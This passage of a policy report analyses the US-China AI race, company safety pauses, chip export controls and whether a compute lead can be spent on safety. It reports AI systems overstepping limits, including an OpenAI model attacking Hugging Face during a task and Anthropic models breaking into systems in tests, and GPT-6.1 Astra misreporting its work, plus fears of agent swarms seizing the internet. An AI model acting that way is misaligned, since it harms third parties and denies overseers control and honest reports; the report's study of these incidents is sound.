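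Fortune (2025) reported that the rival clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader objection stated in its title. The framework gives this objection some support, since the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI began to rewrite the framework in August 2026, so the rival clause may change or be removed.

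### Shorter tests in 2025

The Decoder mentions reports, published shortly before the April 2025 framework, that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. The reports relied on unnamed sources and attributed the shorter reviews to pressure to release models quickly. If the reports were right, this is the clearest known example of a leading company cutting safety work because rivals were close.

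OpenAI's announcement of the framework suggests a more innocent explanation. Its models were improving more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it was building automated tests that could keep up, alongside slower, expert-led studies. Both explanations may be partly true. Automation can save time without making tests less thorough, but companies also release models more often because they are competing.

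The length of a test is a poor measure of a company's care, and so is the number of tests. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of testing well. The change meant fewer tests, but each one might be done more carefully.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

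In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to complete a task. A series of delays followed. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused all work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

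On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider pause. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that the company had stopped work that could run code or reach the internet, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for deployment. Amelia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety, made the pause open-ended for any work that fell short. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her as saying that staff would have to wait "as long as it takes". OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first OpenAI model to do so.

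Later that month a configuration error gave a research model limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models. It resumed after cutting off the models' network access and strengthening its protections, the Kyrgyz news agency 24.kg reports in *После усиления защиты OpenAI возобновила обучение ИИ-моделей* ("OpenAI resumes training of AI models after strengthening protection"). Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found weaknesses in the company's internal controls. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws in the systems it is using, but the researchers have not yet confirmed that every problem is gone.

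In late September OpenAI also canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Bloomberg quotes OpenAI as saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about the work it had done.

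| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Cause it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity |
| Mid-August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and kept its largest run on hold | The Hugging Face attack, possible Critical capabilities and a general tightening of standards |
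| September | Paused training of its most advanced models | A research model had gained access to the internet |
| Late September | Called off GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its instructions or report its work well |

OpenAI did not attribute any of these decisions to a rival's position. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, came closest when he spoke of an urgent need to improve safety across the sector and to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* also reports. He was treating other developers' progress as a reason for more safety work.

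In their written policies, companies cite rivals as a reason they might lower their safeguards, but when they explain why they have slowed down, they cite incidents. These are the companies' own explanations. A company has to explain itself after its model attacks another firm, but it has no reason to announce that it rushed a test because a competitor was close.

### A delay with Anthropic close behind

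OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is some evidence against the expectation that closely matched rivals cut the most corners. OpenAI held the model back even though, according to Bloomberg, it was in a heated battle with Anthropic for business customers. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 was due, depending on the planned October date. That delay is short compared with an American lead over China of several months, but OpenAI could have lost customers to Anthropic because of it.

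Commercial interest may explain part of this caution. Businesses don't want software that exceeds its authority or misreports what it has done, so a model with these faults is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and another incident might have been very expensive.

OpenAI may also have expected Anthropic to be careful. Anthropic had found that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, and both companies had publicly said that it would make sense to pace development. If the two were in a trust dilemma, this expectation would have made holding back more attractive to OpenAI. The release of GPT-6.2 only days before Anthropic's stock market debut suggests that they were still competing, although there is no evidence that OpenAI shortened its tests to meet that date.

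In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 made the gap between Chinese and American AI look much smaller, which might have pushed American companies to be less careful. If news of a close rival has that effect, some sign of it should have appeared in August, but OpenAI was slowing down then. The Hugging Face attack could easily have hidden the effect, however, and K3 changed beliefs about Chinese capabilities more than about Chinese compute. There is no known case in which a company learned something new about a rival's compute while everything else stayed the same.

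### What safety work costs

No company publishes a standard account of its safety spending, so no one can tell whether the share spent on safety rises or falls when a rival gets close. The only figures are scattered ones from the companies themselves. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute it needs. In 2025 Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to occupy 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. Anthropic's original policy mentioned using 1 per cent of compute to bring out a model's full abilities during tests, but the company replaced this with a more general requirement in 2024.

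These numbers can't be added up, because they measure different things. Security staff also protect trade secrets, which a company would want to do even if its models were harmless. But the monitoring figure gives a rough idea of how much a serious precaution slows a company in a race. If the monitoring applied to everything OpenAI runs, the same chips would do about 17 per cent less other work. IFP's estimates imply that each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months of lead, so this would set OpenAI back a little less than a month. The actual delay is probably shorter, since OpenAI requires the enhanced monitoring only for advanced models that can use external tools. A company seven months ahead would still have a large lead after a delay of that size, but one level with its nearest rival would fall behind.

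### Companies with less compute

Most Chinese companies publish less safety work than the leading American ones. In its July 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-, and it failed both Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. ChinaTalk's observation that Chinese laboratories rush to release their models is consistent with this gap.

The same index shows that plenty of compute does not make a company careful. Meta and xAI, both among the largest buyers of AI chips, got a D. Anthropic got the best grade, although it had less compute than Google. The institute warned that its criteria reward voluntary self-governance and disclosure, which are less common in China, where the state regulates AI companies more directly. A low grade may therefore reflect limited disclosure rather than limited safety work. Grades also depend on reviewers' judgement,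 and the institute is a campaigning organisation.

Chinese companies might do less safety work because they are behind and hurrying to catch up. But there are several other possible reasons, some of which would apply even if nobody were racing.

A test for dangerous capabilities takes about the same amount of compute whoever runs it. A testing programme that took 1 per cent of Anthropic's compute budget would take more than 10 per cent of the combined compute budget of MiniMax and Zhipu AI. A small company would therefore have to spend a larger share of its compute on testing even if it had no rivals.

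Most leading Chinese companies release open-weight models, and users can often remove the safeguards of such models by training them further. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 policy that a model released this way might never pass the company's tests for protection against misuse. A company that releases open-weight models therefore has less reason to invest in these safeguards. But open release can also help a company that is behind win users, so this reason is not entirely separate from the race.

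A developer several months behind the frontier usually releases a model with abilities that other models already have, and may conclude that the release adds little risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow for this kind of argument in their policies. The argument is weaker when the earlier models had strong safeguards and the new model has none, because the release then gives everyone access to abilities that the leader had restricted.

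Anthropic points out that California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers of advanced AI to publish safety frameworks, so comparing companies' published frameworks partly measures which laws apply to them. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a similar framework for managing the risks of frontier AI in July 2025. But the laboratory is a state-backed research institute and faces less commercial pressure than a start-up.

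A fairer test would follow the same companies over time. If being short of compute makes a developer careless, a Chinese start-up that gained access to many more chips should test its models more thoroughly, even if its release strategy and the law stayed the same. If fixed costs are the main reason, it should test more thoroughly even if it remains just as far behind its rivals.

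## How governments have used claims about the lead

A company that worries about a rival's compute can buy more chips or work faster, but a government can also limit the rival's access to compute. The United States has tried to do this since October 2022 by restricting chip exports to China. American politicians have also cited the race with China to argue against regulating AI at home. China has promoted its own chips and called for cooperation on safety. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to start a dialogue about AI.

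### How large a lead Washington wanted

For years the United States had tried to stay a few generations ahead of China in advanced technology. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that this was no longer enough and that the country needed as large a lead as possible in the most important technologies, including computing. Three weeks later the government restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, officially to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons programmes.

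Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds another motive, the belief that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance. It says this belief became popular among senior officials after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was a month after the controls began. The belief therefore better explains why Washington later tightened the controls than why it introduced them. By January 2025, Biden's senior officials were telling reporters that every move "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

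Export controls widen a compute lead without slowing any American company. The Biden administration combined them with modest rules at home, including an executive order of October 2023 that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Officials who feared China enough to cut off its supply of chips still thought the United States could impose some oversight without losing its lead.

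### The reaction to DeepSeek

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day, and Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry. DeepSeek said it had trained the underlying model on about 2,000 Nvidia chips of a weakened type made for China. The shock therefore changed beliefs about the value of a compute lead more than beliefs about its size.

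According to Transformer, DeepSeek's R1 prompted fresh calls for deregulation. It gave supporters of an existing policy a new argument, but it can't have caused the revocation, which Trump had promised during his campaign. He also signed a replacement order, which told officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, several days before the stock market fell.

In early 2025, American opponents of AI regulation often cited competition with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Vice President Vance's warning in February that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and OpenAI's warning in March of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters said the country needed the ban to beat China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

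Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued instead that DeepSeek made export controls more important. In April the administration halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the export limits, but it reversed this decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

### Selling chips to the rival

Until January 2026, the Commerce Department by default refused applications to sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, to China. It then began to judge applications case by case, and the government was to receive 25 per cent of the revenue from sales.

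By 11 May the department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee report cited in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. An H200 has about as much processing power as an H100, so the approved chips would have provided nearly as much compute as Epoch AI's lowest estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025.

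In July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). American caution was only part of the reason. After his summit with President Xi Jinping in May, Trump blamed China's policy of relying on its own chips (윤, *엔비디아 AI칩 H200 중국 출하 시작* ["Nvidia's H200 AI chips begin shipping to China"], 2026). An estimate of China's compute based on American approvals would have included hundreds of thousands of chips that China didn't have.

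The sales policy fits badly with the claim that the United States can't risk any of its lead. The administration would not let American companies slow down for fear that China would catch up, but it was willing to sell China chips that would help it catch up. Trump may have gone back to the older goal of staying a few generations ahead. In November he said that Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200, in two or three years "because they'll have something else", as *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) reports. Revenue is another possible motive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that selling more chips to China benefits the United States.

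The government tightened its controls again on 16 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China. The threshold, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives in the department's own unit, is equivalent to about 760 H100s. In Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, IFP estimates that rented chips abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. If China lost all of this and couldn't replace it, an American advantage of 10 to 1 would become about 13 to 1, which would add about six weeks to the American lead by IFP's conversion.

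The November rule followed a scandal over Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented chips to Chinese customers, not a new estimate of the compute gap. American intelligence agencies reportedly suspected her of spying for China. Days earlier, Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, had reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump had approved curbs on chip sales three times and that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had stalled them. The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A president's beliefs about a rival's compute may therefore matter less than which department has to act on them.

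### Different gaps, same conclusion

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to pace their development, and several American politicians responded by citing competition with China. Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues note, and insisted that the United States was ahead and would remain so. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium and that companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they built but stressed the importance of staying ahead of China.

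The next table compares their views with older arguments from Transformer and Abiri, and with Amodei's position as *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes it.

| Date | Speaker | View of the American position | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, head of Facebook | Could fall behind Chinese companies | Don't restrict innovation in areas such as facial recognition |
| May 2025 | Supporters of the ban on state AI laws | Could lose the race | Stop states from regulating AI |
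| September 2026 | Trump | Ahead, and will remain so | Don't slow down |
| September 2026 | Johnson | Has an edge that it could lose | No moratorium |
| September 2026 | Amodei | Ahead | Slow down, but by no more than the lead allows |

Warnings that the lead is threatened and confident claims of a lead have both served as reasons not to slow down or regulate. These positions can be consistent, since someone who thinks any lead is fragile could oppose a slowdown however large the gap. But the arguments then provide no evidence that American politicians would be more careful if they thought the lead was larger. Only Amodei ties the amount of caution to the size of the lead.

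Trump later softened his position a little. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS News in November, but he didn't want to put the country "in a deep second position". Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) also quotes his incorrect claim that China has no guardrails. Since 2023, China has required companies to register public chatbots and assess their security. These rules deal largely with political content and social harms, so a more defensible claim would be that they impose few limits on developing a dangerous model.

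In diplomacy, however, confidence in the lead may have encouraged cooperation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution think tank argues in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's belief that America is ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks with China. This is one analyst's reading, but it's the closest recent American policy has come to a country feeling secure enough in its lead to cooperate.

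### Research on the race narrative

Abiri, a law professor in China, calls the case for deregulation the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that companies and officials in both countries use it. He doesn't dispute that there is a race. Instead he asks whether deregulation would make a country safer even if there is one, which he says requires three assumptions to hold:

- the speed a country gains by dropping its rules gives it a lasting lead;
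- regulation slows innovation considerably;
- getting ahead without safeguards makes the country more secure.

He rejects all three, but the evidence is uneven. He argues that the lead won't last because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Such percentages are a poor measure of a capability lead, and China is still well behind on tests that measure the gap in months. On the second point, he acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules. A rule that makes a carmaker develop a cleaner engine may improve the product, whereas delaying a model's training by six months could make the model arrive later without making it better.

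His third argument is the strongest because it doesn't depend on the size of the gap. If a model helps terrorists make a biological weapon, having built it first doesn't protect a country. However, this only shows that some safeguards are worth slowing down for, not how much a country should slow down.

The Transformer article is based on a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. The paper traces how technology companies have used competition with China in advertisements, policy papers and congressional hearings since 2017, and which policies they sought. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, for example, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His company sold AI services to the Pentagon and had received a $249 million contract. As with the Air Force's estimates of Soviet missiles, the people who described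 the largest threat stood to gain from the response.

This method can show who said what and who profited, but not whether the US government would have acted differently without the rhetoric. A claim can be true even if a company benefits from it. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. It also discloses that its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research organisations the article describes as influential, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

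People who take the race seriously reply that the rivalry is real no matter who profits from it. China has said since 2017 that it wants to lead the world in AI, and its companies are close enough behind that a long American pause could let them overtake American ones. Amodei, who wants more safety work, considers that prospect a serious danger to national security. The critics argue well against the claim that rivalry justifies removing safeguards, but less well against Amodei's claim that it limits how long one country can slow down alone.

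### How Beijing reads the American lead

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Chinese government has responded to companies' shortage of compute mainly by trying to replace American chips. It had created a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, long before the export controls. But the controls gave Chinese AI companies their own reason to buy domestic chips, since Washington could cut off Nvidia's at any time.

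In public, Chinese commentators tend to stress how small the gap has become. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, quotes several Chinese experts on the American debate of September. They argue that Amodei's call to slow down and Johnson's refusal both aim to contain China and preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a leader struggling to keep its lead naturally wants its rivals to slow down.

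The charge has some basis. Amodei's proposal combined pacing with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, and he expected such measures to widen the American lead over the next three to five years. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as a plan for the leader to slow down only after making sure nobody can catch up. But Ma also predicted that no company would slow down, even though OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August.

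If officials in Beijing believe what the Global Times prints, they will discount any American offer to slow down. In a trust dilemma, such doubts make restraint harder for both sides. But the article may not reflect what officials privately think. At a press conference the same week, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering" and confrontation but also called on all countries to develop AI together.

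### Is China racing to superintelligence?

DeepSeek has aimed to build AGI from the beginning, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. Chinese companies have also worked hard to train their models on Nvidia chips abroad. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other companies had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China.

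The Chinese government's plans put more weight on using AI throughout the economy than on building superintelligence. Its "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI by 2027 and 2030, but none for superintelligence. This supports the doubts of Rendall and colleagues about whether China is racing. In the summer of 2026, Xi said that AI should be "always under human control" and called for early warning and emergency response systems. Some Chinese companies are also deliberately limiting their models' hacking abilities, according to Khaleej Times, which would be surprising if they were willing to take any shortcut to catch up.

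The Chinese government's decision to discourage H200 purchases is more informative than any speech because it meant giving up computing power. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years, and thought the first country to build it would dominate the others, should have bought every chip it could get. Protecting domestic chipmakers this way makes more sense for a country planning for a contest lasting decades. However, China gave up less than it appears, because its companies could still rent better chips abroad. If China kept turning down H200s after losing access to those rented chips, that would be much stronger evidence that it isn't in a hurry.

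On the public evidence, several Chinese companies want to build superintelligence, while the government wants to be strong in AI but hasn't made superintelligence its priority. This evidence doesn't rule out a secret programme, and the government could change its mind quickly. The companies' ambitions matter even if the government doesn't share them, since a company can cause a disaster without a national plan.

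### The security dilemma

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state feel less safe. The second state responds in kind, and the first takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both can end up worse off even if neither wanted to attack.

A rival's motives are especially hard to judge in AI because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An export control that Washington sees as a way to keep AI out of Chinese weapons also holds back China's economy, and Beijing cannot tell which effect Washington cares about more. In 2024 an official US commission advised Congress to create a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. A Chinese planner who considers that advice alongside the chip controls might suspect that the United States is seeking lasting dominance.

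A calculation with numbers invented for this report shows how controls could backfire. Suppose Beijing thinks that racing would give it a 30 per cent chance of preventing an American victory but would add 10 percentage points to the risk of disaster. Its enmity is 0.3, meaning that it considers an American victory 0.3 times as bad as a disaster. The expected benefit of racing is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is less than the expected harm of 0.10 from the added risk, so Beijing doesn't race.

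| | Chance that racing prevents an American victory | Enmity | Value of racing | Cost of the added risk | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 30% | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.10 | Holds back |
| Moderate controls | 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.10 | Races |
| Severe controls | 10% | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.10 | Holds back |

Moderate controls make Beijing less likely to succeed, but they also lead it to believe that an American victory would be worse than it had thought. They backfire in this example because enmity doubles while the chance of success falls by only a third. Severe controls work because they make racing nearly hopeless, although a state in that position might turn to sabotage or force instead.

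The evidence that this is happening is mixed. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that after the November rule, China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures. But Xi met Trump two days later and spoke about managing differences, and the Chinese account of the meeting didn't mention chips. China's drive for domestic chips began before the American pressure, although it looks like a response to it, and building chip factories doesn't show that China is cutting safety. A Chinese decision to speed up frontier AI or weaken its AI rules because of the controls would confirm the theory, but no such decision is publicly known.

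When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, American policymakers discussed restricting Chinese models on national security grounds, and developers at a leading Chinese laboratory now fear a ban. The developers see open models as a way to win customers, but some people in Washington see them as a threat. Rendall and colleagues advise the United States to improve safety both alone and with China, and to avoid provoking a race that China hasn't clearly joined.

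### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington. At the summit, Xi and Trump agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-US AI Dialogue", while the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House's name does not mean that the two governments had agreed to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense.

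In October, a group of investigators reported that a fleet of AI agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had been collecting information from a map app. Tencent said that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways during tests but that it had found no sign of deliberate targeting. If such agents entered a power company's network in the other country, its government might take the intrusion for an attack. A quick explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation if that government believed it.

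In a November speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This could be more useful than the hotline for slowing a race, because rivals know so little about each other's precautions. However, a rival's account of how it tests its models doesn't prove that it tests them that way. As of 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

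Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions by itself, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi only as calling for cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* ("Xi Jinping's request to the US to keep AI 'under human control'").

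Neither government has offered to limit its compute or the speed of its AI development, and Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The agreements cover accidents and military use, and they don't require either side to give up any of its position in the race. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two presidents expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

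## Whether a compute lead can be spent on safety

The talks between Washington and Beijing leave both countries free to develop AI at full speed, so an American slowdown would, for now, be unilateral. Many people who want one argue that the United States could give up some of its lead and still come first. It could use that time, or the chips that would have made it faster, for safety work. On this view, a larger lead allows more safety work, so anything that widens the lead should also lower the risk of disaster.

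A compute lead can be spent on safety only if someone controls it and knows roughly how large it is. Extra time or chips must also make AI safer. The leader has to spend the lead instead of keeping it, and the rival must not respond to a wider gap by doing something dangerous.

### Amodei's version of the argument

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner described the United States first building a "healthy lead", then giving up part of it for extra alignment work once AI had begun to automate AI research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that this stage has begun. He writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His other reason is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents with similar aims and greater abilities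 could take over the internet.

Amodei wants every leading company to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The plan would slow development without stopping it. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

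Amodei therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible". He asked Washington to stop China from buying powerful chips or the machines that make them, to act against smugglers, and to keep Chinese companies from renting computing power in other countries (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Beijing called the plan a Cold War script.

The chip controls are essential to the plan. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The American lead is about seven to nine months, so under his limit the United States can't gain even one extra year on its own. It would need China's cooperation or a much larger lead, such as the two years or more that IFP hopes to achieve with all its proposals combined.

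### How much compute a leader could move

Parrack is more optimistic because he thinks the important American advantage is compute rather than lead time. He would, for instance, cap the compute that laboratories use for research while continuing to deploy AI. He estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes a laboratory about 1.9 times as fast. If so, a laboratory with that advantage could move some of its chips to safety and still keep up.

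The next table shows this calculation. It assumes that both laboratories are equally capable and start with all their compute in research, and that speed rises with the square root of compute.

| Leader's research compute moved to safety | Remaining research compute, relative to the rival's | Research speed, relative to the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 43% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
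| 71% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The leader can move 71 per cent of its compute to safety and security before its research speed falls to the rival's. This figure holds under any rule that converts compute into speed the same way for both laboratories. Because speed grows with the square root of compute, moving 43 per cent slows the leader by only a quarter. Parrack suggests stopping about there, when the leader still has twice the rival's research compute. Its lead would then keep growing while it used the rest of its chips for safety and security.

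In practice the leader probably has less compute to spare, because the measured gap has not widened as it would if the leader were progressing 1.9 times as fast as the follower. If Chinese laboratories keep up by learning from American models, a leader that moved 71 per cent of its research compute to safety would lose ground at first, although the follower would have less left to copy as the gap narrowed.

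Parrack also argues that pacing might not slow a company down overall, as with a runner who does not sprint at the start of a long race. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to pauses and a cancelled release, which a steadier pace might have avoided. That is possible, but one company's setbacks over one summer are weak evidence. The pauses were also a kind of safety work, and a careful company would have spent some of that time on safety anyway.

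### If China pools its compute

Parrack's figure of 3.5 compares one laboratory with another. The Chinese government could order several companies to combine their chips, and Parrack considers what would happen if the United States could not do the same. Suppose each Chinese laboratory has the same amount of compute.

| Who pools | Compute ratio | Leader's speed if it moves nothing | What it can move before speeds are equal |
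|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.5 to 1 | 1.9 | 71% |
| Two Chinese laboratories | 1.75 to 1 | 1.3 | 43% |
| Three Chinese laboratories | 1.17 to 1 | 1.1 | 14% |
| Four Chinese laboratories | 0.88 to 1 | 0.9 | Nothing |
| Everybody in both countries | 9 to 1 | 3.0 | 89% |

If four Chinese laboratories pool their compute, the American one falls behind even at full speed, with none to spare for safety. This roughly matches the earlier estimate that all the chips in China would equal those of one large American company. If both countries pooled everything, the United States could move almost nine tenths of its research compute to safety without falling behind. The lead available for safety therefore depends less on how many chips each country has than on who can direct them.

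China would be slow to pool its chips for one project, because they come from different makers and are spread over many data centres, some of them outside China. Its companies would also lose chips that now serve their customers. The United States could watch for signs of pooling and end its slowdown if they appeared. This would work only if it noticed within weeks or months, and intelligence agencies have taken years to correct some of their estimates of a rival.

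Parrack's calculation about deployment has a similar problem. Parrack estimates that if China put half its compute into research and the United States merely matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left to run AI workers (8.5 units against 0.5, given a starting ratio of nine to one). This assumes that all American laboratories together use only as much compute for research as China does. If four American companies each matched China's research compute, the United States would have 7 units left, or 14 times as much as China. That is still a huge advantage, and Parrack suggests using some of it to field several AI defenders against every AI attacker.

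### What the extra safety work could achieve

The tables show only the downside of moving compute, but the model in Gan's paper can also be used to estimate a benefit. When development runs at full speed in the model, half of compute goes to research and 5 per cent to safety, and the dangerous period before AI surpasses the best human scientists lasts 18 months. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later step less dangerous. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the compute used for safety.

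Suppose that the whole industry moved 71 per cent of its research compute to safety, which would leave 14 per cent of all compute for research and raise the safety share to 41 per cent. Gan did not publish this case, but the paper's formulas give these results:

| | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18 months | 75% |
| Same chips moved to serving customers | 26 months | 57% |
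| Same chips moved to safety | 26 months | 15% |

Delay alone helps, because safety knowledge grows with time. Also moving the chips to safety research helps much more, even though eight times as much compute makes safety learning less than twice as fast. The delay of nearly eight months is about as long as the American lead.

These numbers should not carry much weight, because they rest on judgements rather than measurements. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, an organisation that forecasts AI development. The estimate of how productive safety research would be relies on a judgement in the same example that independent assessment of each company's risk, with a government cap, would cut the danger to about 40 per cent. Someone who thinks researchers do not yet know which safety problems to work on would expect far less from extra chips. Amodei answers that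 this was a good objection in 2023, when studying the alignment of weak models was like studying human psychology in bacteria, but that current models provide plenty to study.

### Capping compute or delaying releases

ChinaTalk examines how Chinese laboratories would respond if American ones slowed down. It concludes that American laboratories could slow down and still keep a lasting lead more easily than many people think, though the outcome depends on the kind of slowdown.

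Limits on what companies put into research, such as a cap on compute, would shorten the lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes several times more compute, so a company loses less of its lead than the share of chips it gives up might suggest. If each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months of lead, a company that gave up half of its research compute would lose 3.25 months, and one that gave up 71 per cent would lose just under six. Chinese companies would remain short of chips.

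Under the other kind of slowdown, companies keep building but hold new models back for longer to test them. Chinese laboratories would then have to wait longer for models to learn from. Suppose an American company finishes a model, releases it two months later, and sees a Chinese equivalent seven months after that, so its true lead is nine months. It then holds the next model back six months longer than the last.

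- If Chinese progress does not depend on American releases, the equivalent still arrives nine months after the American model was ready. The true lead is unchanged, but the Chinese model comes only one month after the American release.
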